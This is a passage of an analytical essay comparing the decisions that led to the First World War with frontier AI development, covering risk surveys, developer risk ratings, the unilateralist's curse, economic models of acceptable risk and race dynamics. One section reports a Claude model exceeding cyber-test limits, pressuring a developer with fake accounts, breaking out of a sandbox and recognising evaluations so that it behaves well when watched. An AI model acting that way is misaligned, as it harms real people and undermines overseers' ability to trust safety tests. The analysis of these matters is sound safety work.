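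Bloch's economics even gave them a reason to hurry. Howard explains in a later essay, *The Great War: Mystery or Error?*, that the professionals knew no economy could stand a prolonged war. They concluded that the war would have to be short, and that the only way to keep it short was to attack and win quickly. This reasoning treats the need for a short war as a reason to expect one. A government that would be ruined by a long war certainly needs any war it fights to be short, but its enemies may not let it end quickly.

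The officers' answer was not absurd, since attacking armies did break through in 1918. But the remedy most of them trusted in 1914 failed, with terrible loss of life. They also had a professional reason to trust it. Howard notes that Bloch was telling soldiers they faced a problem they could not solve, which few people want to hear about their own job.

A person who warns of a danger therefore has to do more than overcome disbelief. An AI developer may agree that an uncontrollable system would be a catastrophe and respond with better training, monitoring and security. This can be the right response if the safeguards are good enough, and engineers have made many dangerous technologies safe enough to use. But a developer who sincerely believes in the danger may still have inadequate safeguards.

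### How far estimates of AI risk differ

Nobody can run a trial of superintelligence the way European officers could test a rifle on a range, and people who know the field well give very different estimates of the danger. The largest survey of researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025. They invited people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, about 15%. The answers date from October 2023, before the most recent advances.

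Grace and colleagues asked about human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, in three different ways:

| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Humans' inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. About two-thirds thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

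The estimates are also not very reliable. Loss of control is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so the second outcome in the table cannot be more likely than the first, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Different groups of respondents answered the different versions, so individuals did not necessarily contradict themselves. But the result suggests that many respondents had no settled number in mind, and that mentioning a particular mechanism made the danger seem greater. The low response rate is another reason for caution, since people who worry about the subject may be either more or less likely than others to answer.

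Forecasters with a good record on other questions tend to be less worried about AI than AI experts are. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median "superforecaster" gave 0.38%. The institute later had 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical study each other's arguments for eight weeks. The two groups still disagreed widely at the end, when the median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

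Developers differ even more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going really badly, while LeCun has put his own estimate below 0.01%. At least one of them is badly wrong, unless they mean quite different things by catastrophe. Both figures are for AI in general, but a developer deciding whether to release a system needs an estimate for that system. Someone may think that AI as a whole has a 25% chance of ending in disaster and that next month's model is almost certainly harmless.

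### A low rating and tests that a model can recognise

Anthropic publishes estimates of the risk from misalignment in its Claude models. In June 2026 it corrected the summary of its report on Claude Mythos 5, changing the stated risk from "low" to "very low" (Anthropic 2026). It had also rated the risk from an earlier model, Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models", although it admitted to errors in its training, monitoring and evaluation processes.

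The company then learned more about Mythos 5. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, described a test of the model's hacking skills. The institute had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had left its internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

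Later that month the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, attributes the change to greater uncertainty. In November the company rated Mythos 5.2 "low" again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with this rating but complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes such judgements largely by feel.

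Some of the data were encouraging. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox around each model. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

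UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If it behaves well, it may have better dispositions than its predecessors, or it may be doing so because it thinks someone is watching. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of the improvement in newer models each explanation accounts for.

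A developer may learn almost nothing from a safety test if dangerous models can usually recognise it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous, and has a test that every safe model passes and 90% of dangerous models fail. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1%. Now suppose a dangerous model recognises the test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does. It will then pass 96.4% of the time, and a pass will lower the chance that the model is dangerous only to 9.7%.

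This is a worst case. A model can consider that it might be in a test without being sure of it or behaving differently. Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. When Anthropic recreated the incidents in a simulation, newer models sometimes took harmful actions, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. In a real network, they might have been more careful, or they might have made the same claim there.

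Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's belief that it is being tested affects what it does. Reviewers used tools that read the model's internal states, then scored whether the belief had shaped a concrete choice. They found that it had in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says very little about the direction or size of the effect. Without that information, an outsider cannot tell whether the test results make the model look too safe or too dangerous.

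Anthropic does not rely on behavioural tests alone. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models probably cannot do much harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the damage if it occurred. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving AI system were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

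None of this shows that "low" is wrong. Anthropic raised its rating when the evidence got worse, although that was not in its commercial interest, and it let outsiders test its models. But if the rating is mistaken, the developer is like the minister whose generals told him the quick campaign would probably work. If models get better at recognising tests, such sincere mistakes will become easier to make and harder to discover.

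### The most optimistic judge acts

Several companies are making these judgements at once, and one mistaken judgement is enough to release a dangerous system. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse, in a 2016 paper of that name. In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think it would be too risky to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, so the most optimistic member in effect decides for the whole group.

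Suppose five labs can each build the same dangerous system, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe and deploying it. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one deploys is about 67%. To bring that down to 20%, the risk with a single lab, each lab would have to cut its chance of error to about 4.4%.

The problem can arise even if all five labs are equally anxious to avoid a catastrophe, none of them gains anything by being first, and each is right four times out of five.

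Independence is a strong assumption, however, because labs use similar training methods and tests, hire from the same pool of researchers and send their models to some of the same outside evaluators. If a model can fool one lab by recognising a test, a similar model can probably fool the others. The table shows how the risk changes when the labs' judgements are linked, and when the labs agree to deploy only if most of them think the system is safe.

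| Who can deploy, and how they judge | Chance that the dangerous system is deployed |
|---|---|
| One lab | 20% |
| Any of five labs, judging independently | 67% |
| Any of five labs, with a half chance that all share one judgement | 44% |
| Any of five labs, always sharing one judgement | 20% |
| A majority of five labs, judging independently | 6% |
| A majority of five labs, always sharing one judgement | 20% |

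When five labs share one judgement, it is less likely that any of them will make a mistake, but if one does, all five do. The average number of labs that go wrong is one in either case. If the labs judge independently, the four that disagree with a mistaken lab may notice the danger and raise the alarm, but labs that share a judgement have nobody to contradict them. A majority vote among them would also be no more reliable than one lab's opinion.

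Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think, even when they feel sure of their own view. A lab that is the only one willing to deploy should ask what its rivals have seen that it has missed, much as the winner of an auction should wonder why nobody else bid as high. It can do this only if it knows that the others examined a similar system and held back because of the danger. Companies seldom say publicly why they decided against a release, and a rival's silence may only mean that its model is not finished.

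## Leaders who expect ruin and go ahead

Sharing what they know would make labs safer only if leaders who recognise a danger hold back from it. Premise 3 of the argument from self-interest is that leaders will want to hold back, because they rank ruin far enough below the alternative. Some of the men who took Europe to war in 1914 seem to have accepted ruin, in the sense that they recognised a serious chance of catastrophe and went ahead.

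On 29 July 1914, three days before Germany mobilised, the younger Moltke sent the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, a memorandum on the crisis. In it, translated as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* (Moltke 1914), he predicted that only a last-minute miracle could prevent a war that would "destroy, for decades to come, almost all of European civilization". He also wrote that if Austria-Hungary and Russia clashed, Germany would have to mobilise and prepare to fight on two fronts, and that Germany's military position was getting worse by the day.

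### What German leaders said in 1914

Historians often quote remarks of this kind, but some of these remarks come from memoirs or from notes written after the outcome of the war was known. The table lists statements that have a date and an archival source. All except Moltke's memorandum appear in *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch 2012), the reprint of a 1969 article on Bethmann's policy.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Record | Risk of hindsight |
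|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 1914 | Moltke | Germany must wage a preventive war while it still has a reasonable chance | Essay in the papers of Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary | Possible |
| 4 June 1914 | Bethmann | A preventive war "would topple several thrones" | Report by the Bavarian envoy in Berlin | Low |
| 7–8 July 1914 | Bethmann | An attack on Serbia can lead to world war, which would overturn all existing conditions however it ended | Diary of his assistant, Kurt Riezler | Disputed |
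| 14 July 1914 | Bethmann | Supporting Austria-Hungary is "a leap in the dark" and "the most serious duty" | Riezler's diary | Disputed |
| 29 July 1914 | Moltke | The war will destroy most of European civilisation for decades | His own memorandum | Low |
| February 1918 | Bethmann | "In a certain sense it was a preventive war" | A visitor's note | High |

Riezler's entries for July 1914 survive on loose sheets, and some historians suspect that he rewrote them later. But the envoy's report, which does not depend on Riezler, shows that a month before Bethmann promised to support Austria-Hungary, he already thought a war could bring down monarchies and had given this as his reason for not starting one.

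Moltke had some reason to exaggerate in his memorandum, because he was blaming Russia for the crisis and a worse catastrophe made Russia look guiltier. But he also wanted his government to get ready for war, which gave him a good reason to play the danger down.

Later confessions are weaker evidence. *Desperate Counsel in Vienna in July 1914* (Wank, 2008) quotes an account that the Austro-Hungarian diplomat Leopold von Andrian-Werburg wrote in December 1918, which begins, "We began the war, not the Germans". Andrian-Werburg admits responsibility here, but the line doesn't show what people in Vienna had expected to happen.

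Jarausch reconstructs Bethmann's policy as a calculated risk with three possible outcomes. A local war in the Balkans would be a diplomatic triumph. A continental war against Russia and France seemed about as likely as a local one, and the general staff thought Germany had a good chance of winning it. Only a world war, with Britain on the other side, was too dangerous to accept, and on 23 July Bethmann told the Kaiser that Britain was unlikely to enter immediately. He was accepting the risk of one disaster while underrating the chance of a larger one. Leaders can easily do both at once, so it would be a mistake to sort the governments of 1914 into the ignorant and the reckless.

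### Fear of decline

Bethmann went ahead mainly because he thought the alternative was worse. According to Riezler, he said that the future belonged to Russia, "which grows and grows", and that Germany's position would become untenable once Russia finished its strategic railways in Poland. Austria-Hungary was weakening, and if Germany failed to support it, Bethmann expected to lose Germany's last important ally. These fears make *h*, the value of holding back in the inequality, large and negative.

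Moltke's argument for preventive war is slightly different. A state fights a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later, so it compares a war now with a worse one later. Suppose a government thinks a war this year would have a 40% chance of bringing ruin, and a war in three years a 70% chance. If its only aim is to avoid ruin, it should fight now only if it thinks the later war is more than 57% likely (0.4 ÷ 0.7). Below that figure, waiting is safer, even though the later war would be much more dangerous.

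The case for preventive war depends on believing that war is close to inevitable. Moltke believed this, but Bethmann had less reason to, since he had spent years trying to improve relations with Britain and wrote in April 1914 that he was still making progress. In 1918 he said the generals had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated in 1914, "but not in two years". He was defending his own conduct by then, but the remark matches what Moltke had apparently told Jagow before the war.

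*The Consequences of Vienna's Failure to Achieve Surprise in July 1914* (1993) concludes that, for Austria-Hungary, the war "meant to save the monarchy" would doom it. The empire had been losing influence for decades and might have continued to for decades more, but the war destroyed it in just over four years. Its leaders could see the decline and still greatly overestimate the harm of doing nothing.

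### Honour

Some people value honour or rank more than survival. They regard the disgrace of holding back as worse than ruin, so in the inequality −*h* is larger than *D*. They would go ahead even if *p* were 1, so a better forecast of the disaster would not deter them.

The German documents often mention honour. Moltke wrote that abandoning Austria-Hungary would "fatefully violate the deepest bonds of national loyalty". In March 1912 Bethmann told the Kaiser that starting a war would be a sin against Germany's destiny unless the country's honour or vital interests were in danger. But in the same letter he expected Germany to survive any war that others forced on it. In July 1914 honour and security also both favoured supporting Austria-Hungary, because Germany needed its ally. We therefore can't tell from the documents whether either man would have chosen honour if it had clearly meant the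 end of the German state.

Belgium is a better test. On 2 August Germany demanded passage for its army, and promised to leave after the war and pay for any damage. The Belgian government refused the next day, saying that accepting would sacrifice the nation's honour. Its army was far too small to stop the Germans alone. The case is not a pure one either, because Belgium could hope for British and French help and did not start the war. Still, its leaders knew their choice would probably bring invasion, and many people have admired them for it since. Someone who makes such a choice need not be irrational or confused about the danger.

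### A gain worth the gamble

Bethmann also thought Germany could split the alliance against it if Russia backed down or France was frightened into urging peace. If Germany wanted to dominate the continent, as Lieber argues, the possible gain was much larger. Jagow denied any such ambition, writing that, apart from defence, Germany had no war aims that would have justified the loss of life. As foreign secretary he shared responsibility for the war, so he had a strong motive to write this.

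Historians have argued about this since the 1960s, when Fritz Fischer revived the charge that Germany had deliberately gone to war to become a world power, and Gerhard Ritter and others replied that it had been defending itself. In terms of the inequality, they disagree about whether Germany went to war because *G* was high or because *h* was low. Either would defeat premise 3, but they call for different remedies. Other powers can sometimes reassure a government that fears decline, but they have to convince a government that wants to conquer its neighbours that it will fail.

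Decision-makers may also want personal gains. Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, had called for war against Serbia for years. He was also in love with a married woman, Gina von Reininghaus, and wrote her more than 3,000 letters between 1907 and 1915, according to The National Interest's *The Scandalous Love Affair That Started World War I*. Some historians think he hoped to return from a victorious war with enough prestige to marry her. The article's title greatly exaggerates the affair's role, since Conrad could not declare war without the emperor and his ministers. But a general's private hopes can affect his advice, and an argument about the state's interests leaves them out.

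### How much risk would be worth taking

Accepting some chance of ruin can be rational if the gain is large enough, and economists have tried to work out how large a chance is worth accepting. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everybody. He asks how long a planner who cares about everyone's welfare should keep using it.

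The planner has to compare extra consumption with years of life. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and a typical estimate of the value of a year of life is $250,000, roughly six times as much. That ratio rises as people get richer. The planner should stop when it reaches ten, because a 1% chance of losing a year of life then cancels out the 10% gain in consumption.

How soon the planner stops depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a parameter, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, and the planner continues for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer and the accumulated chance of extinction is one in three. If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk is 4%. If γ is 3, the planner accepts a risk of only 2%. If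 the technology has a 2% chance of killing everyone each year instead of 1%, the planner never starts using it in any of the three cases.

With γ at 2, even unlimited wealth adds little to welfare. Welfare in the model is then 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. Life today scores 6, and life with infinite consumption would score 7. In the inequality, *D* is therefore 6 and *G* is 1, so if *q* and *h* are zero, an actor should refuse any risk above one in seven, or about 14%. But people would also get richer without AI. In Jones's fuller model, ordinary growth of 2% a year halves the acceptable risk to about 7%.

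That model treats extinction as a single gamble at the moment people adopt the technology. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

| Value of γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer life changes the answer much more than greater wealth does, unless γ is close to 1. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

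Jones did not intend these figures as policy advice, and he calls the yearly risks in his first model "completely made up". He also assumes that a 10% chance of human extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would reject. But his main result does not depend on treating extinction as a single gamble. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) studies a risk that builds up as AI makes the world richer, and also finds very little tolerance for it when γ is above 1.

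SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Jones is a senior fellow, names Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as one of the developers who face this dilemma. But Jones's planner is a poor model of a lab leader. Jones points out that rich people should be less willing than others to gamble, because they have less to gain from more consumption. With γ at 2, someone who consumes a hundred times the American average already has a utility of 6.99 out of a possible 7. On the simple comparison, that person should accept at most about a 0.14% chance of death for unlimited wealth. A billionaire who knowingly accepts a 10% chance of extinction probably has a reason other than consumption, such as a longer life, fame, a wish to help other people, or the belief that a rival will build the same system anyway.

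### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) gives the prospect of longer life as the main reason to risk building superintelligence. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette and thinks it is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone alive today will eventually die and 170,000 people die every day.

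He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%.

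Few people would bet their lives on a coin toss for the chance to double their remaining years. Bostrom allows for this by making later years count for less. Using a figure from health economics, he values a life twice as long at about 1.67 times as much. Someone with those values would refuse the coin toss, but the 97% threshold would fall only to about 93%.

Developers could also wait while researchers made the system safer. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, and often only months, although it is longer when the initial risk is very high. He recommends moving quickly until the system is ready and then pausing before full deployment, because researchers can learn most once they have the actual system to study. The old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch, while the healthy and comfortable, who presumably include most of the people who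 run AI companies, should prefer to wait.

The obvious objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. He acknowledges this, and he wrote in the preface to an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that other important factors would matter for an overall judgement. Leaving out future people can reverse the answer. Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the risk from 20% to 15%. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during the delay, or some 7.6% of the world's population. A person chosen at random would have roughly a 79% chance of living to see a successful launch with the delay and 80% without it, so the delay is slightly against that person's interests. For anyone who cares mainly about whether humanity has a future, the delay is clearly worthwhile, because it raises the chance of survival from 80% to 85%.

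Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains about this omission and adds two more objections. He doubts that ordinary people want what Bostrom's model assumes they want. He thinks most would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in order to live to 1,000, and would not accept even 1%. He also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A patient chooses whether to have surgery, but a lab that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on eight billion people, most of whom had never been asked.

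However, giving future generations more weight can raise the acceptable risk as well as lower it. In Jones's analysis, it falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but can rise above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because all later generations live longer too. The higher figure assumes a choice between taking the gamble now and never taking it. Jones notes that waiting may be best if the risk can be reduced.

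### What AI leaders say about the danger

Several people who lead the development of AI have estimated the chance of catastrophe as a percentage. Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the risk that AI would go wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%" in an interview that Fortune published in July 2023. On 17 September 2025, he gave a figure of 25%, and a 75% chance that things would go really well, according to Axios' *There's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly* (2025).

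If "really badly" meant extinction, Jones's planner with γ at 2 would find a 25% risk far too high for an AI that brought only wealth, but just low enough for one that also halved the death rate. The second case is closer to Amodei's own reasoning. He told Fortune (2025) that his father's death was behind both his urgency to build beneficial AI and his warnings about it. For someone who thinks this way, holding back means that people die whom AI could have saved.

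He has also described the danger as unavoidable, writing in a January 2026 essay that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). This resembles Moltke's belief that war was coming anyway, and weakens the case for restraint in the same way. By September 2026 his emphasis had changed. He said "We need to slow down" in an interview for CBS News' *"For too long the industry lied" about AI risks* (2026), and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 two months later.

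Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. After his company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good, but that even if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". If he meant this seriously, curiosity makes the disaster somewhat less bad in his eyes, and the usual appeal to self-preservation will have less effect on him. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave no figure but said the same year that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", while describing himself as optimistic.

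In September 2026 the subject reached a much larger audience when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives" (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly supported him. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, had just joined its board. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Hubinger and Christiano may well think they are reducing the danger by working inside these companies, so their presence is poor evidence that they accept the danger.

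*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) objects that no data support such percentages. That is a good reason not to compare them too closely with Jones's thresholds, but it matters less for premise 3, which concerns what leaders believe. A leader who puts the risk at 25% on a hunch has still not ruled out catastrophe, and has continued anyway.

A few people would not regard the end of human control as ruin. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" that AI would inevitably succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this and not resist it. For someone with this view, *D* is small or even negative, so a warning that AI may replace humanity is no reason to stop. If such a person ran a frontier lab, their view would matter a great deal, even if almost nobody else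 shared it.

### Marketing, or trust in later fixes

Many people doubt that the warnings are sincere. Saying that a product might destroy the world makes it sound powerful, and critics pointed out that Hubinger's post came weeks before a stock market flotation that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. If the leaders don't believe their own figures, these statements don't show that anyone is accepting ruin.

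In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, and that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. This evidence makes it hard to believe that companies invented the danger to sell products. It is weaker evidence of what a particular chief executive believes today, since people can change their minds after founding a company, and can keep repeating a warning after they have stopped acting on it.

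Another possibility is that leaders expect to solve the problem before it causes a catastrophe. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark compared the company's research on the inner workings of its models to an MRI scan. Windows Central quotes him as saying that if a model did not "think in the right way", the company could retrain or adjust it. On this reading, Amodei's 25% covers everything that might go wrong across the industry, and he could give a much lower figure for any model that Anthropic releases.

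A leader who warns of ruin as marketing, one who trusts later fixes to prevent it and one who accepts it could all give the same interview, but their private papers might differ. Moltke's memorandum is good evidence because he wrote it for the chancellor, not the newspapers, and minutes or messages from inside a lab would be useful for the same reason. A leader whose warnings were only marketing would probably give a much lower estimate of the risk to colleagues than to the public.

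A leader who really relies on later fixes should be able to say beforehand what the fixes are and which results would show that they work. Suppose two leaders both think there is an 80% chance that researchers will solve a problem by next year, and that deploying the system without a solution would be ruinous. The first will wait if the solution is late, so the system adds almost nothing to the risk, while the second will deploy on the planned date regardless and so accepts a 20% chance of ruin. An outsider could tell them apart if the date arrived without a solution, or earlier if one of them refused to make the release depend on having one.

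A leader who fears ruin may keep building because rivals will not stop, so continuing to build does not prove the fear is insincere. Calling for everyone to slow down is weak evidence of sincerity, because the leader gives up nothing until others agree. It would be much stronger evidence if the leader supported a specific law or agreement that would bind their own company, let inspectors in and delay a profitable model.

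## When holding back does not remove the risk

Premise 4 of the argument from self-interest is that an actor lowers the chance of ruin by holding back. A leader who expects a rival to build the same system anyway does not believe this, and may go ahead despite dreading the result. Political scientists have studied a similar problem in war, where two governments can each expect to lose by fighting and still fight.

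### Why rational states fight costly wars

Bloch and Angell thought the cost of war gave governments a reason to avoid it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, agrees, and asks why governments so often fight anyway. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. Each would win a war for it half the time, and the war would cost each of them 10. Each can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each state between 40 and 60. Fearon argues that such a division nearly always exists because fighting always costs something. The expectation of gain therefore does not by itself explain why a government went to war, since it could have demanded much the same gain in negotiations and avoided the cost of fighting.

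Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why governments miss these bargains. One is private information. A government knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and it has a reason to exaggerate them to get a better deal. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a bargain to war, but one of them would have a reason to break it later and nobody could enforce it. He finds a third explanation, that some disputes are over things that cannot be divided, less persuasive. Powell (2006) argues that such disputes are also commitment problems.

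Private information did a lot of damage in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but the warning had little effect because Russia had a reason to give it whether or not it intended to fight. Jagow had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Bethmann did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he hid how firmly it was supporting Austria-Hungary and avoided asking the British directly what they would do. Fearon thinks the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July.

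A commitment problem also lay behind Germany's fear of Russia's growth. Russia could have promised not to use its future strength to undermine Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but once it was stronger it would have had strong reason to break that promise. Fearon thinks such a deal was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He argues that a declining state may start a preventive war even if it never expects to be attacked, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept when its rival is stronger. He does not think this alone produced the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

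*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's analysis to states developing superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems in particular could lead one state to attack another that was about to build it. Private information and commitment problems could also prevent an agreement not to deploy dangerous AI, because each developer would have to reveal how advanced its systems were and trust the others not to use theirs secretly inside their own organisations.

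### The fear of moving second in 1914

Fearon illustrates one kind of commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise to leave him alone. Threatening to retaliate does not help either, because neither could carry out the threat once he was dead.

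States have the same problem if striking first gives a large enough advantage. Suppose that in the earlier example the state that attacks first wins 55% of the time. Each state can then expect 45 from a surprise attack, so a division that gives each of them 50 still keeps the peace. If the attacker wins 65% of the time, each state needs at least 55 to accept peace, and no division of 100 gives both that much. A state that holds back still ends up in the war and will probably lose it. It therefore has a motive for preemption, which means acting first so that a rival cannot.

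People often describe the mobilisations of 1914 this way. Van Evera argues that the cult of the offensive made the July crisis uncontrollable. Germany's war plan certainly depended on speed. The army meant to defeat France before Russia had fully mobilised, so each day of Russian preparation made the plan less likely to work.

Russia began these preparations early. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg stresses the measures short of full mobilisation that the Russian government adopted at meetings on 24 and 25 July. The government tried to keep them secret, which suggests that it knew how Germany might react, but the Germans found out. When Moltke warned that Germany's military position was getting worse by the day, he was partly responding to real Russian preparations.

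Lieber denies that German leaders lost control of events or attacked for fear that their enemies would move first. The Germans' behaviour in the last days of peace gives him some support, because leaders terrified of moving second would not have waited. Bethmann preferred to wait until Russia had ordered general mobilisation, although waiting put Germany at a military disadvantage, because he wanted Russia to take the blame and Britain to stay out. According to notes of its cabinet meeting on 30 July, the French government also wanted its enemy, Germany, to put itself in the wrong. The French president, Raymond Poincaré, wrote that ministers were very satisfied when Germany declared war first.

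Fearon adds that the powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before the crisis, so the advantage of striking first cannot have been large enough to make peace impossible. He thinks this advantage made the crisis more dangerous by leaving fewer settlements that both sides would accept. In the exchange that Jervis and colleagues published, the political scientist Dale Copeland goes further and argues that Germany preferred a continental war to any settlement of the Serbian dispute. If so, the exact order of the mobilisations matters little. Trachtenberg disagrees with Copeland about German intentions but also doubts that military timetables caused the politicians to lose control.

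Preemption seems to have hastened the war at the end, but it was probably not the main cause. If so, premise 4 was mostly true for Germany during July. If Germany had refused to support Austria-Hungary at the start of the month, there would very probably have been no general war that summer. Its leaders could have lowered the chance of ruin and chose not to, for reasons that concern premises 2 and 3. Once the armies were mobilising, a government that held back alone could do much less to lower that chance.

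### A catastrophe that cancels out

Dangerous AI may fit the gunslingers' problem better than 1914 did, because a catastrophe could strike every developer, including those that had held back. In Tan's model, two players are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. It is safe with probability *π* and worth *V* if it is safe. If it is unsafe, both players lose *D*. Deploying costs *I*. The player who deploys first is the leader, and the other, the follower, gets a share *S* of the value. Their average payoffs are:

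Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines. A player choosing between leading and following can therefore ignore it. Setting the two payoffs equal and solving for *V* gives the preemption threshold, above which each player would rather lead than follow:

*V* = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*)

This formula does not contain *D*. The leader's payoff does, however, so *D* affects whether deployment is worth anything to the leader in the first place. Setting that payoff to zero gives the break-even threshold:

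*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*)

Suppose deploying costs 1, the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and ruin would mean a loss of 100 for each player. The preemption threshold is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, and the break-even threshold is 21 / 0.8 = 26.25. The table shows what happens below, between and above these thresholds.

| Value of a safe system | Payoff from leading | Payoff from following | Best choice if the rival is about to deploy |
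|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20.2 | −20 | Let the rival go first |
| 10 | −13 | −20 | Deploy at an expected loss |
| 30 | 3 | −20 | Deploy at an expected profit |

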